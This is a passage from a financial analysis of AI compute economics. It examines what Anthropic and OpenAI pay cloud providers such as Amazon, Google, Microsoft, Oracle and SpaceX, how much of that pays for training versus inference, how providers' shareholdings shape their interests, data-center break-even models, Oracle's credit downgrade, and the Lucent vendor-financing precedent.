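The amounts also change quickly. On 21 October, Parekh (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* that Anthropic's draft prospectus showed $31 billion owed to Microsoft. The public filing five days later showed $44.9 billion.

Finally, the developers can pay their cloud bills only if they keep growing. The Information found that they projected 2029 revenue at 20 to 30 times the 2025 level. Their customers have committed to very little of that. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, as Kahn reported, but had agreed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases.

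Growth so far gives the providers some reason for confidence. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) calculates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has been tripling each year. OpenAI forecast that it would spend about $180 billion on servers in 2029. Reaching that from $45 billion in 2026 requires growth of about 59% a year, far slower than its growth to date. But adding $135 billion to a large bill is harder than tripling a small one, and no AI developer has yet had to earn that much from its customers.

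### How much pays for training and how much for use

Cloud providers charge rent for a chip whether it is training a new model or answering a user's question. The difference between training and use matters for policy because some proposed rules would restrict training more capable models, and others would restrict how people use finished ones.

A developer's accounts only roughly separate the cost of running models from the cost of training them. Running models for paying customers usually goes under "cost of revenue". Training, including the many experiments researchers run before and between large training runs, goes under research and development. Salaries and other expenses can fall in either category.

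Press accounts of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 conflict. Kahn reported $2.4 billion for the cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure used in research. But the prospectus gives only $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure, so the $9.7 billion must include other expenses. It is probably the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay.

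The prospectus total allows a better estimate. If all of the $2.4 billion went on inference, the remaining $6.5 billion, or 73%, paid for research, training and anything else Anthropic runs on its chips. That share would be higher if the $2.4 billion includes costs other than compute, such as customer support, and lower if Anthropic books some inference elsewhere, for instance by treating the cost of serving free users as marketing.

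The 73% figure may be too high. On Kahn's figures, Anthropic's cost of revenue rose by 135% in a year when its revenue rose about fourteenfold. Its spending to serve each dollar of sales would have fallen from about 88 cents to about 15 cents. Cheaper chips, more efficient models and higher prices could all have contributed, but the drop is steep enough that some of the serving cost may have moved to another line in the accounts.

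Epoch AI has published a comparable split for 2025 and figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to release detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Period | Research and training | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | about $6.5 billion | about $2.4 billion | 73% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
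| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch's Anthropic figures come from reports in The Information, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. It calculated the inference cost from a reported 40% profit margin on $4.5 billion of sales. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer because they come from the companies' own documents, but both companies had tiny revenues. A developer with few customers spends little on serving them, so research is bound to be a high share of its spending. This makes MiniMax and Z.ai a poor guide to OpenAI or Anthropic today.

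Epoch left OpenAI out of its comparison for lack of data. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show that 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, but the available figures do not divide Microsoft's total between training and inference. OpenAI has to run its models for a very large number of free ChatGPT users, while Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. This suggests that inference takes a larger share at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

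Anthropic's mix may also have shifted since June. It took on its $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, when it was short of capacity for paying users. If most of that compute served users, inference made up more of the $9.9 billion than the first-half figures suggest.

### What a limit would cost the providers

Research and training made up 60% to 73% of Anthropic's compute bill in 2025 and the first half of 2026. At those shares, its third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion would include $5.9 billion to $7.2 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion to $4.0 billion for inference. The bill covers all of Anthropic's suppliers, including SpaceX.

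Applying the same range to Microsoft gives only an illustration, because nobody outside the two companies knows how OpenAI splits its compute between research and inference. Of the $10 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI in the quarter, $6.0 billion to $7.3 billion would be for research and training, or 6.5% to 8% of Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI spent half its compute on inference, the research part would be $5 billion, or a little over 5%. The weak estimates from the spring would put the share of revenue that depends on developers' research at about 4% to 6% for AWS and 7% to 11% for Google Cloud.

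A limit on training would probably cost the providers less than that, at least at first. A law or agreement would most likely restrict the largest training runs, and developers could continue the small experiments and safety testing that also use research compute. They could also move the freed chips to inference. Anthropic has been limiting subscribers' usage at busy hours, so it could fill at least some of the capacity with paying users straight away. Developers would also still owe their minimum commitments.

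A lasting limit on training could, over several years, reduce cloud providers' revenue by more than developers' current spending suggests. Developers signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity because they expected each generation of models to need more of it. Under such a limit, they would have little reason to sign for more than the minimum, and providers would see the effect in new contracts before they saw it in revenue.

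A limit on using AI models would affect less of the rent that developers pay cloud providers than a limit on training would, since inference accounts for perhaps 27% to 40% of a bill like Anthropic's. But it would also reduce other income that a limit on training would not affect. If a rule kept banks or hospitals from using the most capable models, Amazon and Google would lose commissions on Claude, and Microsoft would lose sales of its own AI products as well as rent from OpenAI.

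A strict limit on use would also reduce the money that pays for training. Anthropic's sales of $17.0 billion in the third quarter covered its whole compute bill, including research. If a limit cut those sales by a third, to about $11.3 billion, Anthropic would have only $1.4 billion left after paying for the same compute, before salaries and other expenses. It would have to cut research, raise more money from investors or draw on its cash. A strict limit on use could therefore eventually lower the rent from training too, whereas a limit on training would not reduce the developer's current sales as long as customers were content with existing models.

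Limits on frontier developers alone would leave most of the world's AI compute unaffected, since Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably use less than half of it. OpenAI, the largest or close to it, had capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The compute these five don't use runs recommendation systems, advertising, business software and the work of thousands of smaller companies. The hyperscalers earn money from much of that whether or not anyone trains a larger model.

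Google Cloud's revenue includes no rent from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini on Google's own chips. Epoch puts DeepMind's compute at the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, so it may use as much as OpenAI. If a limit stopped Google from training larger versions of Gemini, the company would lose no rent and would have chips to spare for customers like Anthropic.

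## Does it matter to a cloud provider which developer wins?

Google collects rent from Anthropic, owns 13.4% of its shares and sells Gemini to many of the same businesses that buy Claude. If Anthropic came out ahead, Google would gain on the first two and lose on the third. Other providers have their own mixtures of ties, and a simple model helps to add them up:

$$\text{provider profit} = m\sum_i c_i C_i + \sum_i s_i V_i + O$$

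The first term is the provider's profit from renting out compute. *Cᵢ* is what developer *i* spends on compute, *cᵢ* is the share of that spending the provider receives, and *m* is the provider's profit margin. The second term is the value of the provider's shares in developers, where *sᵢ* is the fraction of developer *i* it owns and *Vᵢ* is that developer's value. *O* is the profit from the provider's own AI.

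### An invented race

Suppose two developers, A and B, race for ten years. The winner ends up worth $1,000 billion and spends $100 billion on compute along the way. The loser ends up worth $100 billion and spends $20 billion. A cloud provider supplies 30% of each developer's compute at a 35% margin, owns 12% of A and 2% of B, and has no AI of its own.

| $ billion | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
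| Profit on rent | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Shares in A | 120 | 12 |
| Shares in B | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 134.6 | 44.6 |

The provider gains whoever wins, but it gains three times as much if A does. It supplies the same fraction of each developer's compute, so its rent is the same in both cases and the $90 billion difference comes entirely from the shares it owns in the developers. Rent could not make up for that difference, because even if the provider supplied all of B's compute and none of A's, it would earn only $28 billion more in rent profit if B won than if A won.

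The winner can also matter to a provider that owns no shares in either developer. If it supplies half of A's compute and none of B's, it makes $17.5 billion when A wins and $3.5 billion when B wins. This gap is smaller in dollars than the shareholder's but larger in proportion.

The 35% margin is close to what the large clouds report. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39% in the third quarter of 2026, with $17.77 billion of operating profit on $45.98 billion of sales (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). Tunguz, an investor who blogs about cloud companies, gives 35.6% for Google Cloud in the second quarter. These margins are averages over all customers. A developer that orders gigawatts at a time can probably get a lower price than a shop that hosts its website, so 35% may be too high for the largest contracts.

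The invented developers also spend too little on compute. Anthropic has signed compute commitments of about $900 billion, which is 60% of the roughly $1.5 trillion it was worth when it went public. The invented winner spends only 10% of its value. If the winner spent $600 billion and the loser $120 billion, the provider would make $197.6 billion in its better case and $107.6 billion in its worse one. The difference would still be $90 billion, but the worse case would bring in more than half as much as the better one.

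### What the providers own

When Anthropic went public in November, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. At the offering price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon had paid about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, for a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion.

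By early December Anthropic's shares were trading near $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). At that price Amazon's stake was worth about $233 billion and Google's about $212 billion. Amazon's stake had gained about $72 billion in two weeks, more than the $46 billion of services its cloud business sells in a quarter. Amazon could not quickly turn its stake into cash, because it holds about twice as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering.

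Some of the gain has already reached Amazon's profits. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, found that Amazon made $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Over nine months Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly on Anthropic stock, about as much as its cloud business earns in three and a half quarters at the latest rate. These gains make its profits volatile. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% in the third quarter even though cloud profit rose 55%, because it had booked a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier.

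The table below applies the model to the real positions. It multiplies the value of each provider's main contracts with the two developers by the same 35% margin and shows the result beside the value of the shares at the offering price. The contracts run for different lengths of time, and OpenAI's may be less binding than Anthropic's. A dash means there is no known position or no public figure.

| Provider | Rent profit, Anthropic | Rent profit, OpenAI | Shares in Anthropic | Shares in OpenAI |
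|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $39 billion | $48 billion | $161 billion ($289 billion if all its notes convert) | $15 billion at cost, up to $35 billion more promised |
| Google | $42 billion | – | $147 billion | – |
| Microsoft | $17 billion | $88 billion | undisclosed | about 27% |
| Oracle | – | $105 billion | – | – |

Amazon's rental income depends little on whether Anthropic or OpenAI wins, since it supplies both on a large scale. Its shareholdings give it more to gain from Anthropic's success. A 10% rise in Anthropic's value is worth $16 billion to Amazon, or $29 billion with all the notes converted. A 10% rise in the value of its OpenAI shares would add at most $5 billion, counting the full $50 billion investment at cost.

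Microsoft is more exposed to OpenAI than to other developers, through both cloud rent and shares. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). OpenAI's $10 billion equalled as much as 30% of that, though part of the $10 billion is OpenAI's revenue share. Microsoft's backlog grew 84% in the year to June, but only 25% excluding OpenAI.

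Microsoft's profits barely reflect the value of its OpenAI stake because it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses. Amazon, by contrast, raises the recorded value of its Anthropic stock when new investors pay more for it. Microsoft also holds some Anthropic shares. It committed $5 billion in late 2025 and took part in the private sale alongside the public offering.

Oracle resembles the hypothetical provider with one tenant. About half of its $638 billion backlog comes from OpenAI, and it has no known shareholding in OpenAI or Anthropic that could offset its losses if the wrong developer wins. The credit-rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to one notch above junk and named OpenAI as a central risk.

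### Fees from the marketplaces

The model leaves out the clouds' commission on marketplace sales. Those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 but 44% over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so the third-quarter share must have been about 40%.

Cloud providers sold about $6.8 billion of Claude through their marketplaces in the third quarter, nearly as much as the $7.8 billion they sold in the whole first half. But Anthropic's direct sales grew faster, and the providers earn no commission on those.

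Estimates of how much the clouds keep differ widely. Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus implied that they kept about 16 cents of each marketplace dollar in 2025. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which would be more than a third of marketplace sales in those months. Either the clouds' terms improved a great deal or the two figures cover different payments. On Bloomberg's figure, the clouds collected more in six months than the nearly $2 billion Anthropic had once expected to pay them for the whole year.

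Commission is the way of earning from developers that depends least on which one wins. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's catalogue has more than 11,000 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. A bank that switches between these models within the catalogue remains Microsoft's customer. Nadella said the number of customers using models from several developers had grown fivefold since the start of the year.

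### Google's own models

Amazon's Nova models and Microsoft's MAI models don't compete for the lead as Google's Gemini does, so *O* matters most to Google. A rough calculation for a business choosing whether to spend $100 on Gemini or Claude shows how much the choice matters to Google.

If a customer spends $100 on Gemini, Google makes a profit of perhaps $36, assuming that Gemini earns the same margin as the rest of Google Cloud. If the customer spends the $100 on Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic spends about $58 of it on compute, based on the ratio in its third-quarter accounts. If Google supplies a third of that compute at the same margin, it makes a profit of about $7.

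Google also earns a commission when customers buy Claude through its marketplace. At 16 cents per dollar, Google makes about $23 in total, which is less than it makes from Gemini. At the higher rate that Bloomberg's figure implies, it makes about $42, which is more than it makes from Gemini. So whether Google loses anything today when a cloud customer prefers Claude may depend on the commission rate, which outsiders can't see clearly. Over the longer run, Google would still rather sell Gemini, because it owns all of the Gemini business and only 13.4% of Anthropic.

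The calculation also assumes that Google has enough chips for both. In the spring Tunguz quoted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying that the company was "compute constrained in the near term" and that cloud revenue would have been higher without the shortage. During a shortage, Google can't use the chips it rents to Anthropic for Gemini or for other cloud customers, so its true profit on the rent is what remains after subtracting the profit it would have made from those other uses.

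Tunguz argues that Google's position is the strongest because it owns both the model and the chip, so it keeps a margin that Microsoft gives up as a reseller. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 20.7% to 35.6% in a year while its sales grew by 82%. The timing fits the argument, but such growth also spreads fixed costs over more sales, which would raise the margin whoever owned the model.

### SpaceX as landlord to a rival

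SpaceX builds Grok but also rents data centers to Anthropic, a rival in which it has no known stake. Everything it makes from Anthropic is therefore rent, so the deal is a good test of whether a model builder can profit from a rival's success. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies published a few months apart.

| | SpaceX's terms, June 2026 | Anthropic's terms, October 2026 |
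|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all capacity, expected in December |
| Length | to May 2029 | into 2029 |
| Total | about $44 billion to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First chance to give notice | after three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice, either side | 90 days | 90 days |

The large total is far from certain. If either side gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, the first would end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. Between December and the end of May, Anthropic would pay at most about $18.6 billion.

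The rent has nevertheless changed SpaceX's finances. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, up from 19.5% the quarter before. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic, which had overtaken the US government as the largest. SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit that quarter.

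Reflection AI, a smaller developer, also rents from SpaceX and will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). With Google's $920 million a month and Anthropic's $3.1 billion, SpaceX will receive about $12.5 billion a quarter once all three are paying in full, close to everything it earned in the third quarter.

The technical trouble that Constantin described at Colossus 1 explains why SpaceX had spare chips there. But the original contract also covered part of Colossus II, a newer site. In the prospectus passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. So SpaceX gave a competitor room, for the money, in the same complex where it was building its own next model.

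SpaceX also made sure it could take the capacity back. Musk wrote of the original lease, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." If Grok became popular, SpaceX could reclaim the chips within months, and if Anthropic left, SpaceX expected to find another tenant. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce. SpaceX had a motive to say this, since it was arguing that it did not depend on the contracts and so did not have to publish them. Its claim was also more believable at $1.25 billion a month than it is at $3.1 billion.

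### Why a supplier likes rival buyers and cheap models

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, as with printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. AI models and computing power are complements, so a company that sells computing power gains when competition makes models cheap.

Suppose a task costs a business $10, of which $6 pays for compute and $4 is the developer's markup. The business runs 100 tasks, so the cloud takes in $600 and the developer $400. Then a rival appears and the markup falls to $1. At $7 a task, the business finds uses for 200 tasks. The cloud now takes in $1,200, and the developers share $200. The cloud's gain depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price, but its revenue falls only if the cheaper model leads them to use less compute.

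Having several buyers also protects a cloud provider's prices. A single buyer could wait for a lower price, but when two developers want the same building, each risks losing it to the other by waiting.

Nadella's remarks to investors in July fit this theory well. He called models "an input" and said that "every model is substitutable." He also promoted Microsoft's own cheaper models, one of which he said matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on common Excel tasks at a lower cost. But he was making the case for customers to keep control of their data and have a backup when a model fails, so the remarks don't prove a plan to drive down developers' prices. Tunguz reads them as "a virtue you emphasize when you do not own the frontier".

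Cheap, interchangeable models could help Microsoft's cloud business but would reduce the value of its roughly 27% stake in OpenAI. Amazon and Google face the same conflict through their stakes in Anthropic.

### Owning parts of competing firms

An investor who owns shares in competing firms has less reason to want them to compete. If developer B cuts its prices, its profit might rise by $4 billion while developer A's falls by $10 billion. An investor who owns only B would gain, but one who owns 12% of each would lose about $0.7 billion and would prefer that both firms leave prices alone. Customers gain from the price cut, which is why competition authorities care about such holdings.

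Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can instruct it to raise prices or buy less compute. But as suppliers they influence how much capacity each developer gets and when, and Anthropic told investors that marketplaces give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". No public evidence shows that either company has used this influence or information to reduce competition.

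We can use the model to compare what a provider gains by renting out compute with what it loses as a shareholder. Suppose Anthropic spends an extra dollar on compute only to keep level with OpenAI, without gaining any sales. Anthropic's owners are a dollar poorer. A provider gains *m* × *c* in profit from renting out the compute and loses *s* on its shares, so it comes out ahead only if *m* × *c* exceeds *s*.

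Amazon's minimum contract is about 12% of what Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. At a 39% margin, Amazon therefore makes about 5 cents on each dollar Anthropic spends on compute and loses 14.6 cents on its shares. Google makes about 5 cents and loses 13.4. Even if Google earned its full margin on the systems that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, it would make only about 11 cents. Microsoft roughly breaks even on OpenAI, since it still receives perhaps 80% of OpenAI's compute spending and owns about 27% of the company. Oracle has no known shares that could lose value, so it gains on every dollar.

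On these figures, Amazon and Google, the two largest outside shareholders in Anthropic, would lose from spending that buys nothing, so not every cloud provider profits from wasteful racing. That loss depends on the spending being wasted, however, and investors have so far raised Anthropic's value enormously while its compute bill grew. As long as they believe that more compute brings more sales, Amazon and Google gain both from selling compute and as shareholders.

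### When the winner's money goes elsewhere

The hypothetical race had only two developers, and the provider had ties to both. If the winner is instead a third developer that builds its own chips and data centers and has sold the provider no shares, A and B both lose and are worth $100 billion each. The provider then makes $18.2 billion in total, compared with $134.6 billion if A had won. For Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, Google is that third developer. Google rents some chips from SpaceX, but a victory for its Gemini models would mostly benefit Google.

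The winning developer can also choose another cloud provider. OpenAI's largest contract is with Oracle, although Microsoft backed OpenAI years earlier. Anthropic has built software that assigns each job to the chips that suit it best, across several clouds and four makes of chip. Forlini reports that this took years of investment. Such software makes it easier to make suppliers compete or to leave one.

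Anthropic also plans to lease data centers from partners it chooses itself, and it expects this plan, Anthropic Direct, to take a growing share of its compute spending. In the invented race, if the provider's share of A's compute fell from 30% to 10% and A won, the provider's rent profit would drop from $12.6 billion to $5.6 billion. A provider that owns shares would lose little, since it would still make $127.6 billion in total, but one without shares would lose more than half its profit. The real providers are partly protected because Anthropic's minimum commitments run to 2033 and 2036, so it can move only the spending above them. Google will also still sell chips for some of the data centers that Anthropic leases elsewhere.

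Finally, a developer that has beaten its rivals may be able to negotiate lower rent, because providers with spare capacity would have few other customers as large. If the margin in the invented race fell from 35% to 15%, rent profit would fall from $12.6 billion to $5.4 billion.

Suppliers are currently in the stronger position. Rijo reported that Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute in the third quarter, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that SpaceX could end its leases before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. Anthropic had a further $213.8 billion in arrangements that could be terminated or still depended on suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals. It expected only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027.

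If capacity catches up with demand later in the decade and the winner forces rents down, some providers will lose more than others. A dollar off Anthropic's rent makes Anthropic a dollar more valuable, so Amazon would get back about 15 cents of it through its shares. Oracle would get back nothing from a discount to OpenAI.

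## When would racing lose cloud providers money?

A developer that bargains the rent down shrinks a provider's profit, but a provider can also lose money outright. It pays for land, power, buildings and chips years before the rent has covered them. The chips lose value the whole time, and those from the first year of a contract will be old by the fifth. In July 2026, analysts at the rating agency S&P said they expected Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts". Koharki (2026) quotes this remark with some disbelief in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

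Harder racing helps a provider while capacity is short, because developers compete for every site. But it also raises hardware prices. And because it brings better chips to market sooner and gets every provider building at once, a data center that is full this year can be half empty in four years.

### High profits, little cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. It shows the strain earlier than profit does.

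| Provider | Period | Capital spending | Cloud margin | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | 66% gross | $18.6 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | April to June 2026 | $44.9 billion | 35.6% operating | –$5.9 billion |
| Oracle | Year to May 2026 | – | – | nearly –$24 billion |
| Oracle, forecast | Year to May 2027 | $90 billion to $95 billion | – | nearly –$42 billion |

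Microsoft's margin is a gross margin, which leaves out research, sales and office costs, so it is not comparable with Google's. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. Microsoft expects to spend about $170 billion of that, Alphabet $180 billion to $190 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, which leaves roughly $200 billion for Amazon.

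Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative for the first time in any quarter since the company went public in 2004, Tunguz points out, yet Google Cloud's operating profit tripled in the same quarter. Both can happen because, if Alphabet wrote off all $44.9 billion of its purchases over six years, they would reduce each quarter's profit by only about $1.9 billion. Today's cloud margins therefore mostly reflect the smaller purchases of earlier years.

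S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it studied: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. S&P does not expect a recovery until 2029. But in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company's free cash flow would stay positive in the year to June 2027.

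So far Microsoft's numbers support her. Its operations brought in $58 billion in cash in the September quarter, and it spent $39.4 billion on property and equipment. Subtracting another $7.4 billion of finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat as purchases, leaves $11.2 billion. But Microsoft expects capital spending of more than $50 billion in the following quarter and a faster pace after that, so the surplus could disappear even if sales don't fall.

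About three-quarters of Microsoft's spending in the quarter, or $34 billion, went on short-lived equipment, mostly processors. That is slightly more than Azure's entire revenue, which Microsoft had never before disclosed in dollars, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. However, the equipment also runs Copilot and Microsoft's own research. Hood calls this spending flexible. If demand weakens, she told investors in July, "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component". She is right that a company can stop ordering chips much faster than it can abandon a half-built site, but the chips it already has need to earn back their cost quickly.

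### A site that breaks even at 80%

Suppose a provider spends $50 billion on a site and writes it off over five years, at $10 billion a year. Running it costs $2 billion a year, whether or not it is busy, and tenants would pay $15 billion a year for all of it. The share it must rent out to cover its costs is

$$u^* = \frac{50/5 + 2}{15} = 80\%$$

The provider makes $3 billion a year at full occupancy but loses $3 billion a year at 60%. Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the break-even point.

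| Assumption | Yearly cost | Yearly rent if full | Break-even use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | $12.0 billion | $15 billion | 80% |
| The site lasts four years | $14.5 billion | $15 billion | 97% |
| The site lasts three years | $18.7 billion | $15 billion | Loses money even when full |
| Rent falls by a fifth | $12.0 billion | $12 billion | 100% |
| Investors want 8% a year on money not yet recovered | $14.4 billion on average | $15 billion | 96% |

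The basic case overstates the break-even point in one respect, because buildings outlast chips. If a quarter of the $50 billion went on buildings and power equipment that last twenty years, the break-even point would drop to about 68%. The basic case also leaves out the cost of capital, which would raise the break-even point, and most of these companies are now borrowing.

Delays also reduce profit. Over five full years the site brings in $65 billion after running costs, a gain of $15 billion. If the chips wait six months for electricity but still become obsolete on the same date, the provider loses $6.5 billion of that gain. Such delays are common. Some of the capacity Microsoft rents from outside suppliers was late this autumn, and Microsoft moved those deliveries into the first half of 2027.

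Under a minimum commitment, the danger is that a tenant can no longer pay. Suppose one tenant takes the whole site, pays for two years and then goes bankrupt, by which time the provider has collected $26 billion after running costs. If the provider finds new tenants at once for 60% of the old rent, it collects another $21 billion over the remaining three years and is $3 billion short. If it can fill only half the site at that lower rent, it is $16.5 billion short.

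Racing affects nearly all of these figures, including hardware costs. S&P attributed most of the rise in Oracle's planned spending to higher component prices and new contract wins, and Microsoft also blames part of its spending on memory and storage prices. A provider that agreed the rent before buying the hardware would have to absorb the increase unless the contract lets it pass the cost on.

### Oracle's downgrade

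S&P's July downgrade left Oracle one step above "junk", the grade at which many funds may no longer hold a company's bonds. The direct cause was Oracle's borrowing, according to PPC Land, though press reports often describe the downgrade as a judgment on OpenAI. To keep its old rating, Oracle had to hold its debt to no more than four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. S&P now expects a ratio of around 4.5. Its earlier forecast assumed capital spending of $60 billion in the year to May 2027, but Oracle then announced $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required".

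OpenAI accounts for about half of the backlog that is meant to repay Oracle's debt. In the scenario S&P described, OpenAI fails to raise money or loses its lead in models, and stops paying. Oracle still owes rent on the data centers it leases, and it may be unable to leave those leases or may have to find new tenants on worse terms. On top of Oracle's reported debt, which Euronext gives as $129.5 billion, S&P counts $260 billion of leases that begin between fiscal 2027 and 2029. Moody's, another rating agency, had raised the same "counterparty risk" in September 2025, according to Cyprus Mail (2025), within days of Oracle's big AI contracts becoming public.

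Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare chips for their own products, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* (2026). Oracle has much less work of its own for them. Its cloud infrastructure business made up 27% of revenue in the year to May 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% two years later. Oracle is therefore also relying less on steady software income and more on renting out computing capacity.

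Koharki, an accounting professor, thinks S&P was too lenient. He notes that its figures show Oracle's debt rising 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs rising only 271%. That would require Oracle's average interest rate to fall by more than a quarter, which would be odd for a borrower whose rating has just dropped. Timing could explain some of the gap, since debt taken on late in the period has had little time to build up interest. S&P's own analysts were not very confident either, calling Oracle "a 'show me' story", meaning a company that still has to prove itself.

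Investors have been charging for the risk. In September, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt with credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, cost more than $200,000 a year, a level last reached in 2008. If lenders recover 40% after a default, as is usually assumed, that price implies about a 3.3% chance of default each year, or roughly 15% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

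Oracle still has ways to protect itself. Fortune (2026) reported that Oracle told investors in February it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026 through debt and new shares. It has also begun asking customers to pay in advance. Orders kept growing despite this, which S&P counted in Oracle's favour. S&P would cut the rating again if debt stayed above 4.5 times earnings, or if Oracle no longer seemed on course for positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.

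### Unpaid bills and guarantees

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). Companies normally pay large invoices weeks after they receive them, and the figure does not show that any bill was overdue. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was also growing quickly. If it was about $8 billion in the June quarter, $6.0 billion was about 68 days of sales. On the same terms, the September quarter's $10 billion of sales would leave about $7.5 billion owing even if nothing was wrong. The debt would be worrying if it grew much faster than sales.

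Neoclouds have less room for error, since many of them borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts. Ed Zitron, an industry critic who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, calculates that Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's $5.15 billion revenue in 2025, and he believes that all of the capacity Microsoft rented served OpenAI. CoreWeave's lenders were relying on payments from Microsoft, one of the safest borrowers in the world. Zitron reports that Microsoft declined to extend some of this capacity, and OpenAI then contracted for it directly. Even if the chips are doing the same work as before, the lenders now depend on OpenAI to pay for that capacity, and OpenAI loses money.

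Larger companies sometimes reassure the lenders by guaranteeing a project's obligations. Google has guaranteed $1.4 billion in a project by the neocloud Fluidstack and Cipher Mining, and $1.8 billion in a similar deal with TeraWulf. Both projects are meant to supply Anthropic. Zitron asks why Google would need to do this if data centers were such a safe business. Lenders commonly want a guarantee from a strong company when the tenant is young, so the guarantees alone don't prove the business unsound. They do expose Google to losses in a downturn, although the $3.2 billion total is less than a tenth of Alphabet's quarterly capital spending.

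Nvidia's exposure could be far larger. Tunguz cites reports that Nvidia would guarantee $250 billion of OpenAI's data center leases. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt doubled during July, to 0.82% a year. S&P says that joint ventures, separate companies set up to hold the debt, and guarantees like this one are making it harder to work out who would bear a loss.

### What happened to Lucent

In the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies raised huge sums to build networks, and equipment makers lent them money to buy the equipment. By the end of 2000, Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion of credit, Nortel about $3.1 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. Lucent's promises equaled nearly a quarter of its yearly revenue of about $34 billion.

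Lucent gave Winstar, a wireless internet company, a credit line of up to $2 billion. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more, and owed Lucent around $700 million. A bankruptcy judge later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar into buying equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report the sales, and ordered Lucent to return more than $200 million. Lucent's revenue fell to about $12 billion by fiscal 2002, though part of the drop came from spinning off its chip business.

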